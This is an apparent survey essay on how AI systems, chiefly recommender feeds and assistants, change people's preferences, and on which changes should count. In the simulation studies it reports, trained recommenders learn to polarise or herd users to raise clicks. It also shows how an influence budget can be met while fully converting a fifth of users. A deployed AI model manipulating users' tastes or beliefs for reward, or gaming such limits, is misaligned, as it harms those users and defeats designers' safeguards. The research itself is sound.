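An assistant can stay silent and a trainer can send no nudges, but a social media feed has to show something, so it has no obvious form of inaction. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, the system chooses between news and clickbait. They treated showing news as inaction because they expected a ranking based on readers' upvotes to show news by default, but they admitted that this choice was somewhat arbitrary.

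Researchers who study algorithmic amplification, or how ranking changes what people see, have tried several baselines. The most common may be a feed with the newest posts first, and others are random posts, a different recommender, and no platform at all. Comparing with the newest-first feed isolates the effect of ranking, while comparing with no platform measures the effect of the whole product relative to whatever people would have done with the time.

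The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that after a month on a ranked feed, 4% of users believe a certain conspiracy theory (this and the other figures are illustrative).

| Baseline | Users who would believe the theory | Apparent effect of the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | 2% | Two points more |
| Random posts | 5% | One point fewer |
| Newest posts first | 6% | Two points fewer |

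If the designer used constrained real-time reward with the newest posts as the baseline, the company would have to change its ranking until 6% of users believed the theory.

ParetoUD is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. Suppose Bob already uses a feed that shows him conspiracy content at every step, and the designer takes this feed as the baseline. Influenced Bob's total over ten steps is 1000, and each step without the content lowers it by 200. He now vetoes every change, so the only permitted policy is to keep showing the content. With silence as the baseline, the same rule and scores protected natural Bob. ParetoUD treats the selves equally only in that each may block a loss relative to the baseline, so the self that the baseline suits best has the most to lose from a change.

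Some preferences may have no baseline. If people construct preferences through interaction with a system, as *Constructive Alignment* suggests, someone who had never used a chat assistant might have no view on how bluntly it should disagree with them. And if many assistants are available, the realistic alternative to using one may be using another, which would also influence what people want in its own way.

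Carroll and colleagues conclude that the baseline is still useful for theoretical analysis, and that designers should be more cautious about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define. This advice seems sound, but a feed designer can't learn from it what a cautious feed would show. Reporting results against several baselines would at least show when a claim of harmlessness depends on only one.

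### When the natural course is a bad one

Even a well-defined baseline has no special moral standing, because it includes the effects of other people's advertising, propaganda and pressure. If fast-food advertising would have weakened Alice's resolve by June, natural-shifts reward uses the standard that the advertising produced. Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids the assistant to help her resist, even though she asked for that help.

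The same problem can arise in education, even when no one intends harm. Suppose a pupil would come to hate mathematics if left alone, and a tutoring system could prevent it. Natural-shifts reward evaluates the later lessons by the preferences of a pupil who hates the subject, so the system may drop those lessons. The constrained rule requires the system to leave the pupil as likely to come to hate mathematics as they would be without it. ParetoUD allows the lessons only if the pupil who hates mathematics also prefers having them.

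Defenders of the baseline can reply that a designer is more responsible for changes the system causes than for changes it fails to prevent, even if the natural course is not good. This view is reasonable when the designer is a company that profits from what its users come to want, since such a company is badly placed to judge which changes are improvements. It also suits a product that people use for purposes other than changing their preferences, such as finding a route or reading the news.

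The comparison with inaction is less convincing when the person has asked to change. Someone who installs an app to help them stop smoking does so because they expect to keep wanting cigarettes without it. Measuring the app against inaction would show how much it had influenced them. To decide whether that influence was welcome, the designer would have to look at what the smoker asked for and how the app brought the change about.

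## Recommender systems: models and measurements of preference change

A video feed may change what people like even though few of them ask it to, whereas someone who installs an app to stop smoking has asked to change. Researchers have modelled how feeds could change preferences, simulated the process, and run a few large experiments on real users.

### How clicks become rewards

Most large recommenders predict several reactions to each item and combine the predictions into one score. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe such a system on a Chinese short-video app with over 400 million daily users. The system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, then predicts how long the user would watch each one and whether they would like or share it. It weights these predictions according to the company's business goals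 and sends the user the 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores. An average user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds.

The weights given to user actions determine what counts as success. For example, a system might give a weight of 1 to a click, 10 to a save and −2 to opening an item and leaving at once.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a save | Chance of leaving at once | Score |
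|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 30% | 2% | 25% | 0.0 |
| Item B | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

Item A would win on clicks alone, but item B has the higher weighted score.

"Long-term value" usually means that people come back. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that predicts this at Pinterest. They studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% became regular users, meaning they were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers checked what these people had done on the day before the change. Clicks and light browsing across many topics at first seemed to predict regular use. After the researchers controlled for how much each person had been shown and how they usually behaved, both were linked to a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while saves and deep exploration were still linked to a higher one.

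They turned these findings into three rewards. The first is a discounted sum of the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation in the same session. The second is a penalty when someone opens an item and leaves within about a second without doing anything further. The third gives extra weight to engagement with items unlike any of the user's established interests. In live tests lasting three to four weeks, the first reward raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. An early version of the penalty used the same time limit for everyone and reduced retention among less active users, so the team gave those users a shorter limit.

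None of these measures records whether people are glad they came back. A system can also raise long-term value by changing who stays. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, which the system cannot tell apart. Users have fixed tastes and leave after the first item they dislike.

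| | Chance of liking category 1 | Chance of liking category 2 | Expected likes if shown only category 1 | Expected likes if shown only category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 95% | 79% | 19 | 3.8 |
| Second type | 10% | 81% | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Average | | | 9.55 | 4.01 |

A short-sighted system shows category 2, which is more likely to please a random user. The best long-term policy shows category 1 and immediately loses most users of the second type. The average taste of the remaining users then shifts sharply towards category 1, although no user's preferences have changed. A company therefore needs to track the same users, including those who leave, before it can conclude that its product has changed anyone's preferences.

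### How tastes respond to exposure

Models of taste differ mainly in how they assume seeing an item changes a person's preference for it. Exposure might make people like the item more, bore them, or strengthen an existing dislike.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a model that covers the first and last of these. They represent a person's taste p and an item q as lists of numbers, one for each feature, scaled so that each list has length 1. The person's liking for the item is the product p · q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each showing, taste changes to

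p_t + η (p_t · q_t) q_t,

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how strongly people respond. Taste moves towards items the person likes and away from items they dislike.

For example, suppose η is 0.5, the item is (1, 0) and the person starts at (0.50, 0.87), so their liking is 0.50. The first showing adds 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 to the first number, which gives (0.75, 0.87). Rescaling this gives (0.65, 0.76).

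| Showings so far | Taste | Liking for the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.76) | 0.65 |
| 2 | (0.79, 0.61) | 0.79 |
| 3 | (0.89, 0.46) | 0.89 |

Someone who starts with a liking of −0.50 goes to −0.65, −0.79 and −0.89 instead, so repeated exposure hardens their dislike.

In this model, a recommender can easily please a person by finding something they like slightly and showing it repeatedly. In the example, the total shortfall from a perfect liking of 1 is about 1.3 points, however long the system runs. If a catalogue has fewer items than users, everyone near a given item comes to share the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety mode collapse. Such a system still scores almost perfectly on how much users like what they see.

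Boredom, which researchers call satiation, makes repeated content less enjoyable. Someone might enjoy a first cooking video at 8 points, a second in a row at 6 and a third at 4, then recover after a break. A system that plans ahead will then mix in other topics. It also has less to gain from pushing the person towards cooking, because real-time reward favours influence that raises enjoyment lastingly, and here the extra enjoyment fades. Simulated recommenders can therefore look manipulative or harmless depending on how researchers assumed people respond to repetition.

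### Keeping preferences stationary

Dean and Morgenstern propose rewarding a recommender for preserving a person's initial tastes. The reward at each step is p_t · p_0, the match between the person's present and initial tastes. Always showing the item closest to the person's taste scores poorly because their taste gradually moves towards that item.

The proposed solution is to choose at random among several items whose effects on the person's taste balance out. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees from the person's taste, on opposite sides, and the system shows each half the time. On average, each showing multiplies the part of taste along the original direction by 1 + 0.75η and any part perpendicular to it by 1 + 0.25η. After rescaling, the perpendicular part shrinks, so the person returns to their original taste. If the items lay 60 degrees to either side, the two multipliers would swap and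 the perpendicular part would grow. The method therefore needs a catalogue with enough suitable items around each person's taste.

Keeping taste stationary also requires people to become less sensitive to recommendations over time, because otherwise each one keeps shifting their taste. The system must also estimate the initial taste, and Dean and Morgenstern point out that it can do so only by making recommendations, which already change that taste. Keeping taste stationary also reduces enjoyment somewhat. In the 30-degree example, a person who keeps their original taste has a liking of 0.87 for each item, whereas their liking for a single repeated item would rise to almost 1.

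In this model only recommendations change taste, so keeping taste stationary is the same as not influencing it. Real people's tastes also change for other reasons, so holding them at their initial state would be a form of lock-in.

### Users who protect their own opinions

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, ask what users can do for themselves. In their model, opinions range from −1 to 1. When a user clicks on recommended content, their next opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion, their friends' current opinions and the content. When they don't click, the average excludes the content.

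Suppose a person has no friends in the network, an innate opinion of 0 and a feed that always recommends content at 1. The weights are 0.4 for the innate opinion, 0.3 for the person's own latest opinion and 0.3 for the content. If the person always clicks, their opinion rises to 0.30, 0.39 and 0.42, and settles at about 0.43. If they then stop clicking, it falls to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03. Unlike in Dean and Morgenstern's model, the effect wears off, because their innate opinion always pulls them back.

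A reactive user in this model lowers their chance of clicking each time they find their opinion has strayed too far from their innate one. If they halve it each time, a chance of 80% becomes 40%, then 20%. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations and the friends' opinions are far enough from the innate opinion, the chance eventually falls to zero. The recommender then has no direct effect on this person, although it can still influence them through friends who click. Whether the strategy is worthwhile depends on how much the person values their original opinion compared with the content they give up.

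If many users behaved like this, a platform would lose clicks by changing them, so it would have less reason to do so. But the strategy assumes that people notice the change and still want to reverse it. Natural Bob might stop clicking when he feels himself drawn in, but once he has become influenced Bob, he no longer wants his old opinion back.

### What simulated recommenders learned

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change people before anyone releases it. Their method has four steps:

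1. Collect records of what a platform showed its users and what they chose.
2. Train a network to infer each user's current preferences from these records, on the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer, with some randomness.
3. Let the network simulate how the same users would choose and change under a new recommender.
4. Penalise the new recommender if the simulated changes depart too far from changes the designer considers safe.

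One standard of safety is that users keep their initial preferences, and the other is that those preferences change as they would under random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. The penalised recommender therefore maximises an equally weighted sum of three scores for the chosen items, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. In effect, it averages real-time reward, initial reward and a version of natural-shifts reward.

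The researchers needed to know users' true preferences, so they tested the method on simulated users. They represented each preference as a direction on a circle and started all users' preferences near 130 degrees. They made users choose more predictably when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees. More predictable users produce more engagement, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users' preferences towards those directions. It could do this because the simulated users shifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

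The table gives the average totals when the recommenders trained directly on these simulated users.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

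The long-horizon recommender gathered users into one small region of the circle and earned the most engagement. The short-sighted one moved them the same way, but less. The penalty largely prevented this, but it cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

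The method also worked when the network learned how users change from 10,000 recorded runs of ten steps each. A penalised recommender trained on the network's simulated users scored 15.52 across the three measures, close to the 16.05 achieved with direct access. But the network underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, giving it a total of 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a company could have used it to choose between the two.

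*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender of political news. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Simulated users change in one way, based on studies of polarisation. An article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

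If each opposing article multiplied that chance by 1.1, for instance, seven right-wing articles would take the strong left user to the maximum. Showing these seven first and left-wing articles afterwards would yield about 18 clicks on average (0.7 + 17.25), compared with 12 for showing only left-wing articles.

The recommender learned this strategy through Q-learning. It spent roughly the first quarter of the run inferring the user's politics, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side, and the rest showing articles the user now liked more. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with the sides reversed, but not on centrists, because the simulation gave it no way to polarise them. It also used the strategy on types of user that were absent from its training.

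A much cruder rule earned similar rewards by recommending sources at random for the first third of the run and then recommending only the one with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this a further concern, because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a safer one did about as well. The result also suggests that a company in this position could avoid deliberate polarisation with little loss of reward.

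Both simulations show that standard training can find a way to increase reward by changing users, if one exists, and the researchers made sure that one did. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their model of polarisation as greatly simplified. Their users couldn't leave in disgust or get bored, and nothing outside the feed changed them. Researchers need experiments on real people to find out whether training could find such a way to change them.

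### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, the short-video app studied by Luo and colleagues ran a week-long campaign against late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received one of the videos, compared with 2% of the second.

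During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and total use was 2.18% higher. The effect on total use faded after about six weeks, but night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

The researchers' explanation is that the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity videos and so had rarely tested it. The reminders supplied the test. When people responded, the system revised its estimate of what they liked and kept using the new estimate after the boost ended. Three findings support this account:

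- The feed shifted towards games, anime, sport and other categories that had gone together with celebrity videos before the campaign. Games, for example, rose from 3.92% of recommended videos to about 4.07%, and the shift lasted.
- People became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, this rise should have been largest in the related categories, but it was not.
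- Viewing of live streams, which the boosted feed does not supply, did not change.

This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not observe the system's estimates. They concede that the reminders may have strengthened people's attachment to the app as a whole. A real change in taste could also produce some of the same pattern, because a system that tracks taste would have shown people more celebrity videos and games if the campaign had made them keener on both. The theory also predicted the largest response among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated responses were consistent with this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

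A change in the platform's estimate of a person's preferences can look the same in usage data as a change in the preferences themselves. To tell them apart, researchers could offer both groups the same menu of videos, chosen without using anyone's history. If only the estimate had changed, the groups' usual feeds would differ but their choices from this menu would be similar, whereas a change in preferences would make those choices differ too.

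The distinction affects what a designer should fix. If the campaign changed only the estimate, protecting users' preferences from influence would not have prevented the extra late nights, because the system had become better at serving a taste they already had. That taste may still conflict with something else they want, such as sleep. Luo and colleagues measured usage, not well-being, so their results don't show whether people were pleased with the improvement.

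### Changing the feed and asking people afterwards

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they ask the person directly. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. According to La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador*, 4,965 people completed the experiment, 76% of them had used the algorithmic feed before it, and the researchers worked without X's cooperation.

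People who switched from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards more conservative positions. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues favoured by Republicans, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other side did not change detectably. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable shift.

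Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry partly by whom people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and users who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these activists after the algorithm was turned off, so the chronological feed still showed the activists' posts. Part of the lasting effect therefore comes from the list of accounts a user follows, and not only from changes in the user's mind or in the platform's estimate. Users might return to their earlier opinions if they cleared the list, but the experiment did not test this.

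The asymmetry may also help explain an earlier result. When researchers working with Meta switched users away from Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election, they detected no change in political attitudes, as Costa recalls in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* If the algorithm had shifted opinions when people first used it, and those shifts outlasted the study, turning it off would produce no change. The two studies also differed in platform, year and content, so their results may have different explanations.

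Shorter-term reactions are easier to detect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports a study that asked Twitter users how they felt about their own political side and the other side after each post. Posts chosen for engagement left people warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological feed did. These are immediate reactions to single posts, and the paper says that lasting effects remain unclear. The News Minute describes a 2025 experiment that re-ranked X feeds to reduce posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. Feelings towards political opponents shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale.

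Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn from a feed's ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the content available to everyone. Experiments that randomise individuals will miss the effect of this change if both groups see the altered content. Users given a chronological feed, for example, still read posts written for the algorithm.

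### Whether systems change people because it pays

The evidence for the different links in the argument varies in kind.

| Claim | Evidence from simulated users | Evidence from real people |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds ways to change tastes when this raises later reward | Carroll and colleagues; Kasirzadeh and Evans | None of these experiments tested it |
| A ranking algorithm can change political opinions | Assumed by Kasirzadeh and Evans | Found on X in 2023, not on Facebook in 2020 |
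| A brief change to a feed can have effects that outlast it | Follows from some models of taste | Found for app use by Luo and colleagues, and for followed accounts by Gauthier and colleagues |
| A deployed system changes preferences because the changed preferences earn more | Only in simulation | Not shown |

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a useful definition for the last claim. A recommender exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The X experiment cannot show user tampering in this sense. The algorithm may have promoted activists' posts simply because they drew immediate reactions. A system that ignored the future would then have promoted them too, and the change in opinion would be a side effect.

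The cause determines which remedies might work. A shorter horizon or a path-specific objective does little about content that gets clicks now and changes people in the process. A penalty on predicted changes, as in the work of Carroll and colleagues, could discourage these side effects too, if the predictions are good.

Pinterest's reward for engagement outside a user's established interests comes closest to a deployed example. Wang and colleagues introduced it because they believe people stay longer when they find new uses for the site. In the live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18%. But the test measured what people did on the site, and some may have had these interests all along, in which case the system discovered their preferences without changing them.

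A company could directly test whether training teaches a recommender to change people's tastes because doing so increases its reward. It could use its logs to build two simulated populations, one whose tastes respond to recommendations, as Carroll and colleagues propose, and one whose tastes stay fixed. It would train a recommender on each and compare their recommendations for the same people. If these differed, the company would randomly assign consenting users to one recommender or the other for several months, then give everyone the same menu of items and the same survey. A difference between the two groups' choices would show that training had this effect. Outside researchers can run the survey, as they did on X, but they would need a platform's logs and training system to do the rest.

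## Which preference changes should carry authority

A designer with proof that a feed had changed people's tastes would still have to decide whether the new tastes should count. People often find this easy in particular cases. Many who side with natural Bob against the conspiracy content also side with energised Diana, who welcomes the trainer's nudges. Carroll and colleagues use these two cases to argue that no general rule for combining rewards can match both judgments.

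### Two cases with the same numbers

Their argument has four steps:

1. The two cases have the same structure and the same scores.
2. A general rule U(ξ) takes only this structure as its input, so it favours the same behaviour in both cases.
3. The right behaviour differs, because the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.
4. Any such rule therefore goes wrong in at least one of the cases.

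Carroll and colleagues grant the third step only for the sake of argument. Diana may have good reasons for not wanting to be bothered, and in their table of verdicts they mark nudging her as hard to assess and leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. If inaction is acceptable in both cases, a single rule could handle both. But the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right answers, and Bob's case can be paired with a clearer one than Diana's. Suppose a man with a recurring fever wants every dose of his medicine when he is lucid but refuses it when the fever confuses him, even though a dose would clear his head until the next one is due. His scores could be the same as Diana's, but few people would leave him confused.

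A fuller description might distinguish the cases if its states or scores reflected the fact that conspiracy theories are false and medicine works. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that designers can complete it. People would have to express everything relevant as scores, and the available learning methods mix preferences with beliefs, moods and mistakes, so two very different situations could easily yield the same scores.

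If the selves have no common scale, such coincidences are unavoidable. Suppose tired Diana scored being left alone 3 and a nudge 2. Multiplying both scores by 110 and subtracting 320 gives 10 and −100, and at a fixed horizon this changes none of her preferences between policies. A modeller can rescale the scores of any self that prefers one of two actions to 10 and −100 in the same way. So whenever two selves favour opposite actions, Bob's numbers fit them as well as any others.

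A designer can write a special rule for each simple example, but nobody can write one for every change a social media feed might cause, because the feed influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once. The designer needs some general kind of information, beyond the scores, that separates changes that should count from changes that shouldn't.

### An idealised evaluator

That information might be what the person would want under better conditions. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective privileged reward:

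U_PR(ξ) = the sum over t of R_θ\*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where θ\* is one cognitive state that the designer trusts, whether or not the person ever reaches it. Choosing natural Bob and energised Diana gives the intuitive result in both cases, but only because the designer has put the answer in by hand.

Philosophers have tried to define θ\* in general terms. Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1951) analysed moral claims as claims about how an ideal observer would react, where the observer knows all the non-moral facts and imagines them vividly. Richard Brandt required only that the observer be fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise normal. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a similar target for advanced AI. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains that the AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if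 people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and look for the wishes that converge. Carroll and colleagues apply the same thinking to a single person.

A system can't ask the ideal Bob for his views, so it would have to infer them from the real Bob's behaviour, which requires a theory of the real Bob's mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model can supply one if we multiply every score by a number β, with a higher β meaning fewer errors. If Bob has β = 1 and scores the content 2 and silence 0, he picks the content 88% of the time. He would pick it just as often if he had β = −1 and scored the content −2 and silence 0, which would mean that he hates the content and usually picks what he hates. The second theory is absurd, but it fits his choices equally well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and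 Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler theories doesn't rule out such absurd ones.

The designer also has to choose how to idealise the evaluator. This may be easy for Bob, who would probably lose interest in false theories if he knew the facts. It is harder for Diana, who already knows that exercise is good for her. Imagining her as calm doesn't settle what she wants, because she could be calm while resting on the couch or after a run. Asking what she would want if she were more the person she wished to be doesn't help either if tired Diana wishes she could rest without guilt and energised Diana wishes she were an athlete. The conflict would disappear if both starting points led to the same idealised Diana, but if they led to two, the designer would have to choose between them with less evidence than before.

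The ideal self's tastes may also be wrong for the actual person. An idealised Diana might love ten-mile runs that would injure the real one, so the designer has to ask what the idealised Diana would want for the real Diana. Maximising any fixed θ\* can still move the person's preferences away from it, as when serving Derek's ambition turned him into an unhappy poet.

When people's preferences change because they learn something, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system could usefully aim at what those people would want if they were better informed or had thought for longer. But preferences also change through drift, when people deliberately take up a new way of life, or when they adapt to what an oppressive or addictive environment allows. In these cases, neither the old preferences nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

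### How the change came about

A designer could judge a preference change by the process that produced it instead of by its result. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy here depends on how the change comes about, so a legitimate change can still have a bad result, as when a government comes to power properly but governs badly.

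Ammann compares people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no view on jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. Ammann suggests that the legitimacy of a preference change depends on how far the person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. By this test, Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

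Whether Diana's nudges pass the test depends on who controls the trainer. If she set it up herself, chose the hours and can switch it off, the nudges are part of a process she directs. If her employer installed it and she can't turn it off, they are not, even if she enjoys the exercise. Bob's conversion fails the test if a feed causes it without his asking. If he seeks out the theories and could stop at any time, it may pass, even though the theories are false. Process alone therefore can't explain everything people find wrong with his conversion.

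The ability to stop is also a weaker safeguard once the person has changed. Bob could leave at any time, since a single step without the content would return him to his natural state, but influenced Bob doesn't want to. Some changes that people welcome both before and after, such as having a child, can't be stopped midway. Ammann accepts that the criterion will sometimes rule out good outcomes. Under it, pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful would be wrong unless people had some way to back out.

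A designer could record these facts in the state, for example whether Diana agreed to the nudges and whether the off switch works. The two cases would then differ in structure, so one rule could treat them differently. But giving a system more reward once it has consent also gives it an incentive to obtain consent by pressure or flattery, so the designer would have to apply the same test to the consent.

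### Seeking values one does not yet have

Daniel's story follows an idea from the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose book *Aspiration* (2018) describes how people work towards values they don't yet hold. Carroll and colleagues list Callard alongside L. A. Paul as denying that people have a rational basis for a decision that changes the self. Callard instead locates the rationality in the long process of learning to value something. An aspirant acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a good that the person expects to appreciate more fully later.

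This is hard to represent with the rules considered so far. Suppose Daniel now scores an evening of jazz −2 and a quiet evening at home 1, and would score jazz 8 after enough practice. Under initial reward, he would stay at home. Under final reward, he would go to the concerts, but Elsa would also join the cult, because her scores could be the same. Daniel's reason for going is that he suspects his present score is too low, and neither score represents that suspicion.

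An assistant could take that suspicion seriously without deciding the outcome. It could suggest accessible recordings, explain what to listen for, and ask every few weeks whether he wants to continue. It should also let him conclude that jazz isn't for him. But a designer can't treat every such suspicion as a sign that the preference change is legitimate, because a system can create the suspicion. A conspiracy video might well persuade natural Bob that there is something important he hasn't understood.

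### Preferences about preferences

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people state meta-preferences directly by having reward functions also score transitions between cognitive states. If Diana, when tired, scores a nudge at −100, becoming energised at 150 and being left alone at 10, then the nudge and the resulting change total 50, so she can want the trainer to send the nudge even though she dislikes it.

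Meta-preferences could separate the two cases if people answered like this:

| | Wants the system to act | Wants to be someone who wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | No | Yes |
| Energised Diana | Yes | Yes |
| Natural Bob | No | No |
| Influenced Bob | Yes | Yes |

The designer can use Diana's meta-preference to choose between the two states because it is the same in both, but Bob's changes along with his preferences. The designer could ask Bob which meta-preferences he wants to have, but the system might change that third-order preference too, and the same could happen at every higher order.

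Carroll and colleagues report that the economist David George answered this regress problem in 2001 by arguing that most changes affect only first-order preferences. Even when second-order preferences change, George held, we can still assess someone's welfare as long as the two don't change together. For example, advertising may make a smoker want cigarettes while she still wishes she didn't want them, and we can judge the advertising to be bad for her on the basis of that wish.

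George's answer makes the regress less common, but Bob is the exception it allows for, because someone who adopts a belief system usually comes to approve of holding it. A designer can protect natural Bob by requiring his meta-preference to favor the change both before and after it, but this would also bar a religious conversion that the person now resists and would later value. Asking for meta-preferences is still worthwhile, since it could settle cases like Diana's with a question she can answer in either mood.

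### Limits on how far a system may move someone

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran use "meta-preferences" to mean limits on what a system may do to a person's preferences and beliefs. The system chooses the policy that maximises its estimate of the person's well-being over the whole trajectory, considering only policies that respect those limits.

An inner coherence requirement limits conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values. The designer measures the disagreement at each step, sums it with discounting, and caps the total. For Diana, this favours the nudge if her scrolling conflicts with a commitment to stay fit. Kanwal and Tran want people to adjust lower-level goals to serve deeper commitments, but a measure of disagreement doesn't distinguish this from weakening the commitments to fit the goals. An assistant could therefore restore coherence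 by soothing Alice until she stopped caring about her health. Similarly, Bob might be more coherent if he were thoroughly converted than if he still had doubts.

Reflective endorsement requires that

J_refl(ξ) = D_refl(ξ; θ_H) ≤ ε_refl,

where D_refl measures how dissatisfied the final evaluator is with the trajectory, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate. Dissatisfaction is high if the person would now prefer some readily available alternative. One way to measure it is to subtract the trajectory's total, by the final evaluator's scores, from the best total available. Over ten steps, with Bob natural at the start, this gives:

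| When the system shows the content | Final evaluator | Total by their scores | Best available total | D_refl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Natural Bob | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| At the first step only | Natural Bob | −10 | 100 | 110 |
| At every step but the first | Influenced Bob | 800 | 1000 | 200 |
| At every step | Influenced Bob | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |

If ε_refl is below 110, the system may only leave Bob alone or show him the content at every step. The stricter the limit, the more thorough any permitted conversion has to be. The same numbers apply to Diana, so any value of ε_refl that allows her nudges also allows Bob's conversion.

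Bounded influence compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. The divergence at step t is the distance d between the person's expected cognitive states under the two policies:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The designer sets a total budget B and a maximum δ_max for each step:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(H) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

Suppose we code natural Bob as 0 and influenced Bob as 1, and take inaction as the baseline. Each showing adds 1 to the total. With δ_max = 1, the budget B is the number of showings allowed, so B = 0 allows none, B = 3 allows three, and B = 10 allows one at every step of a ten-step run. If we code tired Diana as 0 and energised Diana as 1, each budget allows the same number of nudges for her.

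Lower limits can still let the system convert some people completely, because the formula averages over possible outcomes. Let B = 2 and δ_max = 0.2. The system can't convert Bob for certain, but it can show him the content at all ten steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise leave him alone. The average divergence is then 0.2 at each of the ten steps, which just meets both limits. If the system estimates well-being by adding up real-time scores, this raises the expected total from 100 to 240. A company with millions of users could convert a fifth of them completely and still meet both limits. A designer could prevent this by applying the limits to each person's actual trajectory.

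Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the person is from the baseline at step t. Even if Bob's belief grew by only 0.05 per step, he would reach a limit of 0.2 after four steps and could go no further. To limit speed, the designer would have to restrict how much the divergence grows per step.

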